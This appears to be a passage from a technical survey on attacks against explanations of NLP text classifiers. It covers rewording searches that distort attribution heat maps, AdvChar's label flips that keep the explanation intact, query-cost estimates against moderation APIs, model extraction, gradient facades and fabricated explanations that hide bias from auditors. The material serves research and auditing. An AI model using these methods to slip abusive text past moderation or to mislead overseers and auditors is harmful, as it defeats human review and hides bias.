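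In the same experiment, the change in the explanations looks much smaller when measured by top-50% overlap. With under 10% of words replaced, the overlap was 0.77 for the search and 0.81 for random choice with DistilBERT, and 0.75 and 0.79 with the adversarially trained model. With 40–50% replaced, DistilBERT's figures were 0.60 and 0.62. The search mainly changed the ranking of the words and moved few of them between the top and bottom halves.

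The adversarially trained model was a BERT classifier that Sinha and colleagues had retrained on texts altered to change its label. It had the lowest correlations in the table, even under random replacement. The gap was even wider on news items, where its correlation was 0.38 with under 10% of words replaced, compared with 0.81 for DistilBERT. Sinha and colleagues don't report results for the same BERT without this training, so the low correlations may be partly due to BERT itself. Still, the results show that training a classifier to keep its labels doesn't guarantee stable explanations. Training aimed at the explanations themselves is covered with the defences.

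ExplainFooler also preserved the predicted label more reliably than its probability. In one example, the classifier gives "a sometimes tedious film" a 98% probability of being negative. Changing "tedious" to "exasperating" lowers that probability only to 97%, but moves the explanation's centre of mass by 0.82 of a position. Two more replacements produce "a occasionally exasperating flick", and the probability falls to 57%. The first change is good evidence that the explanation is unstable. The three changes together are weaker evidence, because the classifier is then close to switching labels and its explanation would be expected to change.

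That last version also contains a grammatical error. On SST-2, average perplexity rose from 131 for the original sentences to about 286 for the versions chosen to mislead DistilBERT's explanations. The replacements added an average of 0.6 grammatical errors per sentence. A reader familiar with normal reviews might notice the replacements, at least when there are several.

For LIME, the correlations with under 10% of words replaced were 0.64 for DistilBERT and 0.57 for the adversarially trained model, against 0.79 and 0.72 for random choice. These figures are harder to interpret than those for Integrated Gradients, which always gives the same result for the same text. LIME samples altered copies of the text at random, so two runs on an unchanged text can differ. Burger, Chen and Le (2023) therefore measured this instability as a baseline in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* before searching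 for misleading rewordings.

### Dividing by the change to the text

A large change in the explanation is less impressive if the text has also changed a lot. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, criticise earlier definitions of robustness, including the one behind TextExplanationFooler, for ignoring this. They propose the ratio

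$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde s}\frac{d\big[A(\tilde s,F,l),\,A(s,F,l)\big]}{d_s(\tilde s,s)},$$

where $d_s$ is the distance between the two texts and the label must again stay the same. Averaging $k(s)$ over many texts gives what they call a robustness constant, although a high value means low robustness. It resembles a slope, since it shows how much the explanation moves per unit of change in the text.

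Their search, TransformerExplanationAttack, orders the words as TextExplanationFooler does but finds replacements differently. It hides a word and uses a masked language model, which has learned to fill gaps in text, to find the 15 most likely words for that place. It hides several words at once to save time. Unlike synonyms from a list, the model's suggestions depend on the rest of the sentence.

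The sentence "press the delete key" shows the benefit. TextExplanationFooler changed "press" to "newspaper", a synonym in the wrong sense. The language model suggested "hit". The two results compare as follows:

| Replacement for "press" | Pearson correlation of attributions | Semantic similarity | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "newspaper" | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| "hit" | −0.05 | 0.98 | 30 |

For "newspaper", the explanation and the text have both moved by 0.2, so $k$ is about 1. For "hit", the explanation has moved by 0.525 and the text by only about 0.02. A denominator this small makes $k$ very sensitive to rounding. A semantic similarity that rounds to 0.98 could be anywhere from 0.975 to 0.985, so $k$ could be anywhere from 21 to 35.

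The experiments used the same five collections and six kinds of classifier as before, and compared the attacks by their robustness constants, totalled over different shares of replaced words. For most combinations of classifier and explanation method, TransformerExplanationAttack raised this total by 30 to 50% over TextExplanationFooler when a sentence encoder measured the change to the text, and by 50 to 150% when the measure was the increase in perplexity. The perplexity-based ratio is not always meaningful, because a replacement can make a text more predictable than the original, which makes the denominator zero or negative.

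Fluent replacements can be less faithful to the original than clumsy ones, because a language model suggests words that fit the sentence even if they change its meaning. In a sports item about the Pittsburgh quarterback Ben Roethlisberger and a rival team's winning streak, the headline "ben vs. the streak" became "ben vs. the steelers", which sets him against his own team. The sentence encoder still gave the two versions a similarity of 0.97, which reflects that both are about the same football game but apparently not that the new headline makes no sense.

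### Whether a changed text deserves a changed explanation

One objection to this kind of test is that if the words are different, perhaps the explanation should be too. The linear classifier gives "this gripping, funny film" and "this absorbing, hilarious film" the same score, and the attributions for both are exactly right. Deleting "gripping" from the first lowers the score by 3, and deleting "absorbing" from the second lowers it by 0.5. Yet the Pearson correlation between the two lists of attributions is −0.01, about as low as TextExplanationFooler achieved on the Romanian news item. A perfectly faithful explanation method can therefore fail the test because the classifier treats near-synonyms very differently.

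Many of the replacements are not even near-synonyms. The edit from "rumsfeld" to "clinton" names a different person, and it removes a word that a classifier could reasonably treat as a sign of world news, since Donald Rumsfeld was the US defence secretary when Romania offered its base. In the attacks on news items, Ivankay and colleagues' program replaced "reuters" about 146,000 times across all classifiers and explanation methods, most often with "goldman". Business is one of the four classes in that collection, so replacing a news agency with what looks like an investment bank is not a neutral edit. The program most often replaced "oil" with "tar".

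The reply is that similar inputs with the same prediction should receive similar explanations. This principle comes from earlier work on faithfulness, and on this view, explanations that break it are unfaithful. "Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers" adds that a doctor who saw two very different explanations for what looked like the same patient record, with the same prediction, would neither understand nor trust the model.

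The practical argument is the stronger of the two. Someone who reads that "gripping" determined the label will naturally assume that a similar word would have done the same, and the linear example shows that this can be false. But the explanation may still be faithful, because faithfulness concerns what the classifier does with the words, whereas the principle relies on what a person or a sentence encoder would judge similar.

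Testing both versions of a text could show whether the classifier relies on different words in each or the explanation method is unstable. If deleting the top-ranked word from each version lowers the probability by as much as its attribution suggests, the classifier does rely on different words, and both explanations are accurate. If this holds for only one version, the explanation of the other is inaccurate. TextExplanationFooler and ExplainFooler only compare attributions with each other, so their results don't separate unstable classifiers from unstable explanation methods.

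The random baseline partly answers the objection. Random replacements from the same lists of neighbours also change the text, but they change the explanation less. The difference of 0.15 for DistilBERT shows that an attacker gains something by choosing replacements carefully. That gain could reflect a flaw in Integrated Gradients or a synonym that DistilBERT handles oddly. Either is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a single heat map.

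### Stability depends on the measure

The choice of similarity measure can decide whether an explanation method looks stable or very unstable. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, using LIME and DistilBERT on a collection of tweets averaging 11 words and a collection of medical symptom descriptions averaging 29. They ran the same kind of word-replacement search with nine similarity measures and counted an attack as successful if the similarity between the explanations of the original and altered texts fell below a threshold. They used 50 examples per collection for each combination of measure and threshold.

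LIME's explanation is a ranked list of words, so these measures compare lists of words. The Jaccard index is the number of words in both lists divided by the number in either. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved. Rank-biased overlap compares the top word, then the top two, the top three and so on, and a parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much more weight earlier comparisons get. At 0.5, the first comparison makes up half of the score.

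One example changed "a lot" to "a lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a patient's description of heartburn. "Heartburn" remained the top word in the explanation. The two explanations had a similarity of 0.75 by rank-biased overlap with a parameter of 0.5, and 0.10 by a measure that Burger and colleagues call Kendall's tau. Their printed formula for Kendall's tau counts the positions where the two lists have different words. It is much stricter than the usual Kendall correlation, because one word that moves up can put several others out of place.

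The table shows the percentage of successful attacks at a 50% similarity threshold. The "adjusted" columns include partial credit when a word's replacement appears in the new list, so "puked" counts as a near match for "vomit".

| Measure | Tweets | Tweets, adjusted | Symptoms | Symptoms, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kendall's tau" (same word in same position) | 100 | 86 | 100 | 96 |
| Jaccard index | 88 | 0 | 98 | 8 |
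| Spearman's footrule | 83 | 2 | 92 | 0 |
| Rank-biased overlap, 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Rank-biased overlap, 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

On the symptom texts, with the same classifier, explanation method and kind of search, the success rate before any adjustment ranges from 8% to 100% depending on the similarity measure. Burger and colleagues attribute the near-perfect success under their version of Kendall's tau to LIME's own randomness, not to the replaced words. Under the Jaccard index and Spearman's footrule, most successes disappeared once synonyms counted as partial matches. They conclude that earlier findings of instability based on such measures are suspect, and they prefer rank-biased overlap. But the adjustment may exaggerate stability, because they applied it only to texts they had already found with the unadjusted measures. A search guided by the adjusted measure might have found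 more damaging texts.

These results do not carry over directly to TextExplanationFooler and ExplainFooler. Both compare attributions position by position, so a replaced word never counts as missing. But the choice of measure matters for them too, since ExplainFooler's results differ between Spearman correlation and top-50% overlap. A reported percentage change in an explanation means little without the measure used and the change that random replacements produce.

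Lower thresholds also made the text worse. In an example about headaches, replacing one word, which turned "pain relievers" into "agony relievers", lowered the similarity to 60%. Reaching 30% took many more replacements, and the patient now reported "assuming headaches". A doctor would probably notice something wrong with the first version, and certainly with the second.

### Keeping the explanation while the label changes

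The opposite attack has a more obvious motive. Someone who writes an abusive comment wants the classifier to label it harmless and anyone who checks the explanation to find nothing unusual. *Attacking interpretable NLP systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack, AdvChar, which changes single characters in the words that the explanation ranks highest and stops if the ranking of the text's words shifts too much.

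In the assumed setting, the attacker sees the label and the explanation, but not the probabilities or the training data. The attack relies on the explanation to choose which words to alter. The tests covered seven classifiers, including BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, on film reviews, news items and questions from Yahoo Answers. The table gives the percentage of texts whose label changed, averaged over the seven classifiers. TextBugger is an older attack that also alters characters but does not use explanations.

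| Texts | AdvChar with SHAP | AdvChar with gradient saliency | AdvChar with LIME | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 65 | 73 | 70 | 69 |
| News items | 53 | 69 | 75 | 58 |
| Yahoo questions | 50 | 64 | 78 | 47 |

AdvChar's advantage over TextBugger is that it alters much less text. On film reviews it changed about two characters, compared with 7 to 15 for TextBugger. Abdukhamidov and colleagues write that AdvChar consistently outperforms TextBugger, but with SHAP it changed fewer labels than TextBugger on film reviews and news items.

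Intersection over union measures how similar the explanations before and after an attack are by dividing the number of words highlighted in both by the number highlighted in either. If each explanation highlights five words and they share four, the result is 4/6, or 0.67. On film reviews, AdvChar scored between 0.57 and 0.77, depending on the classifier and explanation method, while TextBugger scored between 0.28 and 0.36. Part of this difference probably comes from the number of characters each attack changed, since a text with fewer damaged words should keep more of its explanation. A fairer comparison would limit both attacks to the same number of changes.

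An attack that flips the label doesn't necessarily change the heat map, because normalised scores without signs don't show which label a word favours. A familiar-looking map is therefore weak evidence that the label is right.

AdvChar preserves the explanation, and how much this helps an attacker depends on whether a person reviews the output. Vadillo and colleagues point out that when software filters comments without human review, only the label matters to an attacker. A person who reads the text, label and explanation together may notice that the highlighted words don't fit the label. The safest explanation for the attacker is therefore one that suits both classes. In the film review, a heat map that is dark on both "solid" and "crisis" would look reasonable with either label.

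Abdukhamidov and colleagues acknowledge that software which checks the input could also detect the attack by flagging the altered characters. After they briefly trained three of the classifiers on film reviews with such characters mixed in, the attack's success rate fell to about 25%.

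## What a caller without the parameters can do

A facade model, a penalty on attention and a tampered activation function all require changing the classifier, so someone who can only send text to an API cannot use them. Such a caller can use a backdoor only if whoever trained the model planted one and the caller knows the trigger. Callers can still reword their text, and rewording alone can change an explanation a lot. But researchers tested TextExplanationFooler and similar programs in laboratories, where the programs could get the attributions for every text they tried. An outsider can repeat this only if the service returns enough information.

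An attack on an explanation is meant to mislead its reader, so it also matters who that reader is. It could be a moderator who sees a heat map beside each flagged comment, or a journalist who runs LIME on a public classifier. The attacker can run the same LIME as the journalist, but the moderator's heat map may come from gradients that the company doesn't share.

### What current services return

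Several large companies offer text classification as a service, mostly for moderating comments and chatbot conversations. OpenAI's free moderation endpoint returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each category of harm, a score between 0 and 1 for each category, and whether each score applies to the text or to an accompanying image. OpenAI's technical reference, *Moderations*, lists only these four fields. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* describes a similar service that returns a confidence score for each category. The scores in its example have two decimal places, such as 0.02 for war and conflict.

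Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety gives less detail. According to Microsoft's *QuickStart*, it rates hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence on a scale of four levels (0, 2, 4 and 6) or, on request, eight. If the customer has supplied a list of banned terms, the response also names the entry that matched. That entry is a completely faithful explanation of the match, and rewording the text cannot distort it, because a text without the banned term does not match. According to Microsoft, Azure's sentiment analysis returns positive, neutral and negative scores between 0 and 1 for the whole document and for each sentence. Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores comments for attributes such as toxicity, insult and threat, according to the directory entry *Google (Jigsaw - Perspective API)*.

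Two cloud products do return attributions. SageMaker Clarify, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, adds SHAP explanations to a customer's own classifier. In AWS's *Code examples*, the text "This is a good product" gets a score of 0.977 and these attributions:

| This | is | a | good | product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.007 | −0.018 | 0.020 | 0.125 | 0.033 |

The SHAP values add up to 0.152. Since SHAP has its own form of completeness, the same text with every word masked must score about 0.824. Most of the high score is therefore present even without the words, which a heat map that is darkest on "good" would not show.

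The other product is Vertex Explainable AI. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes two methods that could apply to text, Integrated Gradients and a sampled approximation of the values SHAP estimates. It recommends Integrated Gradients for tables and images. Its only text example, an LSTM that classifies film reviews, uses the sampled method. So even when attributions for text are available, they often don't come from gradients.

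Both products explain the customer's own classifiers, and the customer has to turn explanations on. With Clarify, the customer does this when setting up the endpoint. AWS's *Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify* describes how the response then goes back to the customer's application. Someone who types a comment into a website sees the attributions only if the site's designers chose to display them.

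The table shows what each service's documentation lists, as of early December 2026.

| Service | Scores | Attributions | Gradients | Announced change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0 to 1 per category | None | None | – |
| Google text moderation | 0 to 1 per category | None | None | – |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Four or eight levels | None, only matches with banned terms | None | – |
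| Azure sentiment analysis | 0 to 1 per document and sentence | None | None | Ends 31 March 2029 |
| Perspective API | One per attribute | None | None | Ends 31 December 2026 |
| SageMaker Clarify | Those of the customer's model | SHAP, per word | None | Closed to new customers on 30 July 2026 |
| Vertex Explainable AI | Those of the customer's model | Sampled Shapley values or Integrated Gradients | None | Ends 16 March 2027 |

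The dates come from Microsoft, Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AWS's *Clarify availability change* and Google Cloud's deprecation list. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests for Perspective after February 2026 and does not directly help users move to another service. The closure also affects researchers who used Perspective's scores as a measurement tool, which is the subject of *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). AWS (2026) made a smaller withdrawal, closing Comprehend's prompt safety classifier to new customers on 30 April.

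Managed explanation services are disappearing, but companies can still produce explanations themselves. AWS points its customers to the open-source SHAP library, which Clarify already uses, and Google suggests SHAP and LIME. A company that runs these libraries itself can choose who sees the results, so a caller can't tell from the big providers' documentation what a particular product reveals.

### The cost of a search with explanation access

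Suppose a product does show attributions for any text that a user submits. TextExplanationFooler could then run almost as Ivankay and colleagues designed it. It makes one query for the original text, one for each word to find out which words matter, and up to 15 for each word it tries to replace. For a text of $n$ words, of which it tries a share $\rho$, the number of queries is about

$$Q = 1 + n + 15\rho n.$$

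The news items in their experiments averaged 45 tokens. Trying nine of them, a fifth of the text, takes

$$1 + 45 + 135 = 181$$

explanation queries. At one query a second that is three minutes. With the same share, an average restaurant or shop review from Yelp (159 tokens) would take about 640 queries, and an average article from the fake-news collection (919 tokens) about 3,700, or an hour. Fewer than 15 candidates usually survive the filters, which lowers the cost. On the other hand, some of the words tried may yield no useful replacement, and the search then has to try more of them.

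Measured query counts for a related attack are of the same order. Abdukhamidov and colleagues report that AdvChar, which changes the label and tries to preserve the explanation, needed an average of 259 queries on news items when the explanation was a gradient saliency map, 41 with SHAP and 34 with LIME. TextBugger, which uses no explanations, needed about 101. AdvChar does not require numbers from the service because it can convert the colours of a displayed heat map into scores, so a website that shows its users shaded text may reveal enough for the attack.

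The provider does most of the computing. In the Clarify example, the owner allows up to 100 altered copies of the text for each explanation, so 181 queries could require 18,100 runs of the classifier. TextExplanationFooler needs attributions only for rewordings that keep the label. A caller can set Clarify to explain a prediction only if its score exceeds a chosen threshold, so an attacker could filter out the other rewordings automatically by setting the threshold at the point where the label changes.

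The word-ranking step does not work through an API, because the attacker can submit only text, not a zero embedding. The attacker could instead delete the word and compare the attributions of the remaining words. Replacing the word with the mask token is less reliable, since a service may read the token as ordinary text. The simplest option is to skip the ranking, which added little to the attack in the experiments and mattered less as the share of replaced words grew, especially in short texts. Skipping it reduces the number of queries from 181 to 136, and the 45 saved queries are enough to try three more words. The attacker could also start with the words that have the highest attributions in the original explanation, which requires no extra queries, although Ivankay and colleagues did not test this.

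Sampled explanations would make the search less reliable. A five-word text has only 32 combinations of present and masked words, so 100 copies cover them all. A 45-word text has about 35 trillion, so its attributions will vary from one query to the next. A program that keeps whichever of 135 rewordings seems to have moved the explanation furthest will therefore sometimes keep one that seemed to do so only by chance. Repeating the query for the best few rewordings would reveal this and take only a few more queries.

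Ivankay and colleagues did not test SHAP, so their results don't transfer directly to a Clarify endpoint. But ExplainFooler's results on LIME suggest that query-based explanations of text are open to the same kind of search. Google warns in its documentation that attributions are subject to "similar adversarial attacks" to those on predictions.

### Explanations the caller computes from scores

An outsider can produce query-based explanations even if the service returns only scores. Oksuz and colleagues classify these as attacker-derived explanations and point out that disabling an explanation endpoint does not prevent them.

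In *Precise Language Deception*, Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) computed SHAP attributions for GPT-4o-mini, a general language model from OpenAI that they used as a classifier, without needing its parameters or an explanation endpoint. They asked the model to answer with a single digit standing for the class, and the API returned the log-probability of each likely digit. They kept the instruction fixed and altered only the text, then computed the attributions from the class probabilities of many altered copies.

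They used the attributions to change labels, not explanations. In one news item, about a panel that wanted New York to spend more on city schools, "state" had an attribution of 0.021 for world news and −0.019 for business. Replacing it with "commonwealth" changed the label from world news to business. Synonym replacement rarely succeeded, changing the label of 7.65% of the test items for GPT-4o-mini and 2.27% for a fine-tuned BERT. One reason may be that the attack ranked words using a separate set of 100 items instead of computing attributions for each target text.

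A search for misleading explanations would need many more calls, because every explanation query becomes a batch of score queries. Occlusion on a 45-word text needs 46 calls, one for the whole text and one for each missing word. Without the ranking step, the search examines 136 versions of the text, which makes

$$136 \times 46 = 6{,}256$$

calls. With SHAP and 100 altered copies per explanation, it is 13,600. OpenAI charges nothing for its moderation endpoint, so the main obstacles there would be limits on the rate of requests and the chance that someone notices thousands of near-copies of one comment.

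The precision of the scores also limits occlusion. Most single-word deletions will not change the severity on Azure's four-level scale, so most words will get an attribution of exactly zero. If scores are reported to two decimal places, a caller cannot see effects much smaller than 0.01, which in a long text may include the effects of most words.

An attacker can use these attributions to mislead only readers who use the same kind of explanation. If the journalist runs LIME on the public API, the attacker can run LIME with the same settings and search for text that produces a misleading explanation. The attacker cannot search this way against a moderator's gradient heat map, because nothing computed from the scores shows what the heat map looks like.

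### Rewordings prepared on other models

An attacker who never sees the target's explanations can prepare a rewording on a surrogate and hope that it also works on the target. Ivankay and colleagues tested this by running TextExplanationFooler on one classifier and explanation method, then measuring how much the same rewordings changed the attributions of other classifiers and methods. The transferred rewordings were more effective than random replacement, but much less effective than rewordings found by searching on the target itself. In some cases, with about a tenth of the words replaced, they lowered the average correlation by about 0.4 more than random replacement did.

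The attacker in this experiment had one large advantage, because all the classifiers for a given collection were trained on the same data. A real attacker rarely has the data used to train a commercial moderation service. A surrogate trained on other texts, perhaps with different definitions of toxicity, may depend on different words than the target classifier does.

A transferred rewording can also change the label on the target, because the search checked the label only on the surrogate. An attacker who can query the target can guard against this by preparing ten rewordings on the surrogate, submitting each to the target once, and discarding those whose label has changed. The queries need to return only a label, and almost anyone with an account can make ten of them.

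Ivankay and colleagues also built an attack that alters a text without making any queries. They split each collection in half and ran TextExplanationFooler on the first half, for all their classifiers and explanation methods. They then listed each replaced word with its most common replacement, sorted by how often the word had been replaced. To alter a new text, the attack goes down this list and swaps every word it finds in the text until it reaches the permitted share of changes.

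The list for film reviews begins by replacing "movie" with "cinematographic", and further down it replaces "great" with "whopping" and "bad" with "wicked". So "a great movie" becomes "a whopping cinematographic". The list for news items replaces "said" with "avowed" and "new" with "nouvelle". Any human editor would reject these substitutions, and since the attack never checks the label, replacing "bad" with "wicked" could change the label too. The attack can also fail when a text has too few words to replace. The film review "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis" contains none of the words at the top of either film list.

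On the second half of each collection, the lists lowered the correlation between the original and new attributions, but by less than a direct search. Ivankay and colleagues describe the attack as needing no knowledge of the classifier or explanation method. That is true of applying a list, but they built the lists from rewordings for all their classifiers, apparently including the ones they then tested, so it is unclear how well a list works on a classifier that wasn't used to build it. A substitution may also stop working when the classifier changes. OpenAI, for example, plans to upgrade the model behind its moderation endpoint continuously and warns customers that they may have to recalibrate policies based on its scores.

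### Copying the model

With more effort, an attacker can build a better surrogate by copying the target. This is called model extraction, and it usually involves sending the target many texts, recording its answers and training another network to reproduce them. The attacker then has every parameter of the copy and can run any gradient method on it as often as necessary. After that, the attacker sends the target only finished rewordings, to check their labels.

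An attacker doesn't need suitable texts to copy a text model. *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (Krishna and colleagues, 2020) showed that a BERT fine-tuned on another BERT's outputs for strings of random words can become a usable copy of it. Xuanli He and colleagues found in 2021 that word changes that cause errors in such a copy often cause errors in the original too. Both studies concerned predictions, not explanations.

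Copying the model takes more queries than one direct search, but the attacker only has to do it once. Suppose copying takes 20,000 queries (an invented figure). If the service returns attributions, a direct search takes 136 queries for each rewording, so copying saves queries only after 147 texts. If the service returns only scores and the attacker would otherwise compute SHAP, a direct search takes 13,600 queries for each rewording, so copying saves queries by the second text.

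Returned explanations can make copying a model faster, and gradients help most. Milli and colleagues needed 10 gradient queries instead of 1,000 label queries to copy a small classifier of handwritten digits. The amount of data each query returns helps explain the saving. The images have 784 pixels, so each gradient contains 784 numbers and ten gradients contain 7,840, while 1,000 label queries return 1,000 digits. For the twelve-token film review, BERT's gradient would contain 9,216 numbers, a set of attributions 12, and a label one.

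Gradients are also easier to decode. Consider a network with one layer of $h$ ReLU units,

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{h} w_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A_j\cdot x),$$

where $A_j$ holds the weights into unit $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight in the output. A unit contributes to the gradient only while it is switched on:

$$\nabla f(x) = \sum_{j:\,A_j\cdot x>0} w_jA_j$$

If two nearby inputs differ only in whether unit $j$ is on, the difference between their gradients is $w_jA_j$ (up to its sign), which describes everything that unit does. An attacker can find the points where units switch on or off by repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs. Under some assumptions about the weights, this takes a number of queries proportional to $h\log h$, where $h$ is the number of units. An attacker who sees only labels needs a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to $dh$, where $d$ is the number of input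 values. For 784 pixels and 100 units, ignoring constant factors, that is about 460 queries with gradients and 78,400 with labels alone.

The halving step needs inputs that can change by arbitrarily small amounts. A caller who can submit only text has no input halfway between "solid" and "weak", so this technique would not work on a text API even if the API returned gradients. The caller could still train a copy to match the gradients it returned for ordinary texts.

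The reduction in queries has been smaller on larger networks. In another study that Oksuz and colleagues review, Miura and colleagues copied an image classifier without any real images. They reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries with gradients, while a method that used only predictions needed 20 million, so the reduction was eightfold rather than a hundredfold. Yan and colleagues trained copies on predictions and attributions together. Compared with predictions alone, this raised the copies' accuracy by 1.3 and 1.5 percentage points on two simple image collections and by 9.3 and 7.5 points on two harder ones.

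Explanations don't always help a caller copy a model. Oksuz and colleagues copied a simple classifier of breast-cancer records with 100 queries guided by LIME or SHAP, but found per-pixel attributions useless for copying image classifiers. They also warn that many studies change the training method and the explanation at once, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the explanation. All these figures come from experiments on images or tables. None of the moderation services in the earlier table returns anything that would speed up copying this way.

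### Whether a copy has the same gradients

The attacker in this scenario needs the copy's explanations, not only its predictions, to match the target's. For some explanation methods, close predictions guarantee close explanations. Suppose the copy's probability is within $\epsilon$ of the target's for every altered version of a text. An occlusion attribution is the difference between two of these probabilities, so the copy's attribution is within $2\epsilon$ of the target's. The same bound applies to an exact SHAP attribution, which is a weighted average of such differences. LIME's coefficients also depend only on outputs for altered texts, but the bound for them depends on which altered texts LIME samples.

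The altered texts are mostly broken sentences, so an attacker who wants this guarantee has to train the copy on broken sentences too. Strings of random words may therefore be better training material for this purpose than well-written reviews. This is an inference, since Krishna and colleagues chose random words for a different reason, to show that an attacker needs no real data.

No such bound exists for gradients. A copy's gradients could differ from its target's as the rippled score's differed from the smooth one's, or as those of the classifier with a facade differed from the original's. In both cases, though, someone had deliberately changed the gradients while keeping the predictions nearly the same. Ordinary training doesn't optimize for this, so a copy trained in the ordinary way probably matches its target's gradients much better than the worst case.

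Transfer experiments suggest that the explanations of similar classifiers overlap only in part. Ivankay and colleagues' three strongest news classifiers were each about 94% accurate, so any two of them must have given the same correct label to at least 88% of the items. Yet rewordings prepared on one classifier worked noticeably less well on another, though better than random replacement. They would have worked equally well if the classifiers' attributions had been the same. The classifiers also differed in design and in how they split words into tokens, so a copy that starts from the same public version of BERT as its target might match the target's explanations more closely.

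Oksuz and colleagues found that studies of model extraction mostly report how well the copy predicts and how many queries it took, and that fewer compare the copy's explanations with the target's. An attacker can make that comparison only if the service returns attributions, in which case the attacker can also train the copy to match them as well as the predictions. But each token's attribution is a sum over hundreds of numbers, so many different gradients can produce the same attribution.

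### Which attacks are open to an outsider

The most effective attack through the text is a direct search, which only works if the product shows its attributions to outsiders. None of the ready-made moderation services shows them. The attacks that work almost anywhere are weaker, and there is less evidence for them. A moderator's gradient heat map is therefore fairly well protected against deliberate manipulation by commenters if users never see it, though ordinary synonyms can still make it unstable.

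| Attack | Access needed | Where such access exists | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a facade or changing activation functions | Control of the parameters or code | With the model's owner, not with a caller | Good that it works on BERT-sized classifiers, but from few groups |
| Direct search for a misleading rewording | Label and attributions for every text tried | Products that display attributions, including Clarify or Vertex endpoints whose owner passes them on | Good in laboratories for gradient methods and LIME; no test on a commercial service |
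| Changing the label while keeping the explanation | Label and attributions, or a visible heat map | The same products | One study, on seven classifiers and three explanation methods |
| Search against LIME or SHAP that the caller computes | Fine-grained scores and thousands of calls per text | OpenAI and Google moderation, Azure sentiment analysis, language models that return token probabilities | Moderate for LIME; the cost is a calculation, not a measurement |
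| Rewording prepared on another classifier | A similar classifier, and labels from the target as a check | Almost any text API | One study, in which all classifiers shared their training data |
| Precomputed list of substitutions | None when altering the text | Anywhere that accepts text | Weak: one study, apparently on classifiers that had helped to build the lists |
| Copying the model, then searching on the copy | Labels or scores for a large number of texts | Most text APIs | Good for copying predictions; little on whether the explanations match |
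| Copying the model from its gradients | Gradients for chosen inputs | None of the services above | Strong for small image classifiers, untested on text in these studies |

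## When the model's owner supplies the explanation

An API hides a classifier's parameters from outsiders, which limits how much they can verify. The owner can still change the model in any way.

| What outsiders get | How the owner could mislead them | What they can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | By giving the model misleading gradients | The heat map, by computing it themselves, and the model's behaviour on any input |
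| Predictions and explanations | By altering the model, choosing a convenient method or inventing the scores | Behaviour on the texts they submit, but not the gradients |
| Predictions only | By answering test queries differently from ordinary ones | Behaviour on the texts they submit |

### When outsiders have the parameters

Someone who has the model's parameters can ignore the owner's heat map and compute a new one. The owner can mislead that person only by changing the model's gradients, so this is the setting where a facade is worth building.

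Inspecting the model's parameters may not reveal the manipulation. Merging leaves large blocks of zeros in the network's matrices, but Wang and colleagues point out that a developer can disguise them by shuffling the rows and columns and adding small random numbers to the zeros. In their preliminary tests, these steps did not affect the manipulation.

The same threat applies to classifiers that people download from public repositories. Whoever uploaded the model might want to hide a bias or a backdoor from users who inspect it before adopting it. The laboratory results show that this is feasible, but they are not evidence that anyone has done it.

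Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning the model, or distilling it (training a new network to reproduce its outputs), might remove a facade. But either step produces a different model, so if the heat map changes, nobody can tell whether the original had a facade or the retraining changed which words matter. This ambiguity remains for an auditor who has to judge a company's actual model, but someone who downloaded the model can avoid it by using the new one instead. The new model will probably keep any bias in the original's predictions, but if the facade is gone, the gradients will no longer hide that bias.

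An auditor also has to check that the company handed over the model it really uses. Comparing probabilities to several decimal places, on texts the company could not anticipate, is a much stricter test than comparing labels. Matching labels are not enough, because the film-review classifier gave 99% of sentences the same label with and without a facade.

### Invented explanations

An owner who returns explanations along with predictions can make up the saliency scores instead of manipulating the gradients. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes.

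In this version of the attack, the provider first makes the decision with a classifier that uses forbidden features, such as age. It then finds a second classifier that ignores those features but gives the same decision for this one person, and explains that classifier instead. Such a classifier is easy to find. For a yes-or-no decision, exactly half of all classifiers that ignore the forbidden features give the desired answer for any particular input, since each can be paired with one that gives the opposite answer. The person can therefore never detect the lie from a single explanation, because it correctly explains a classifier that could have made the decision.

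Comparing several decisions can expose a false explanation. If a bouncer turns someone away for wearing white shoes and then admits someone else in white shoes, the explanation was false. Le Merrer and Trédan look for incoherent pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in forbidden features but get different decisions. They trained 30 small neural networks on the records of German loan applicants and treated employment, age, being a foreigner, and a combined feature for sex and marital status as forbidden. Replacing all four features with another applicant's values changed 4.25% of decisions, while replacing only the combined feature changed 0.27%.

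If a share $p$ of tests reveals an incoherent pair, a tester who wants a 99% chance of finding at least one needs $n$ tests, where

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.01.$$

That gives 107 tests when all four features change and about 1,700 for sex and marital status alone. Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555, for a 99.9% chance. A provider can make this harder by limiting queries or blocking accounts that send many similar ones.

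A heat map is harder to refute than the bouncer's excuse, which amounts to a rule that white shoes lead to refusal. Suppose "male" has a gradient attribution of zero in the film review, but replacing it with "female" flips the label. The owner can reply that the classifier is flat near this text and steep further away, as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ was, and this may be true. The two versions of the review prove that the label depends on the gender word, which may be all a complainant needs, but they don't prove that the owner invented the heat map.

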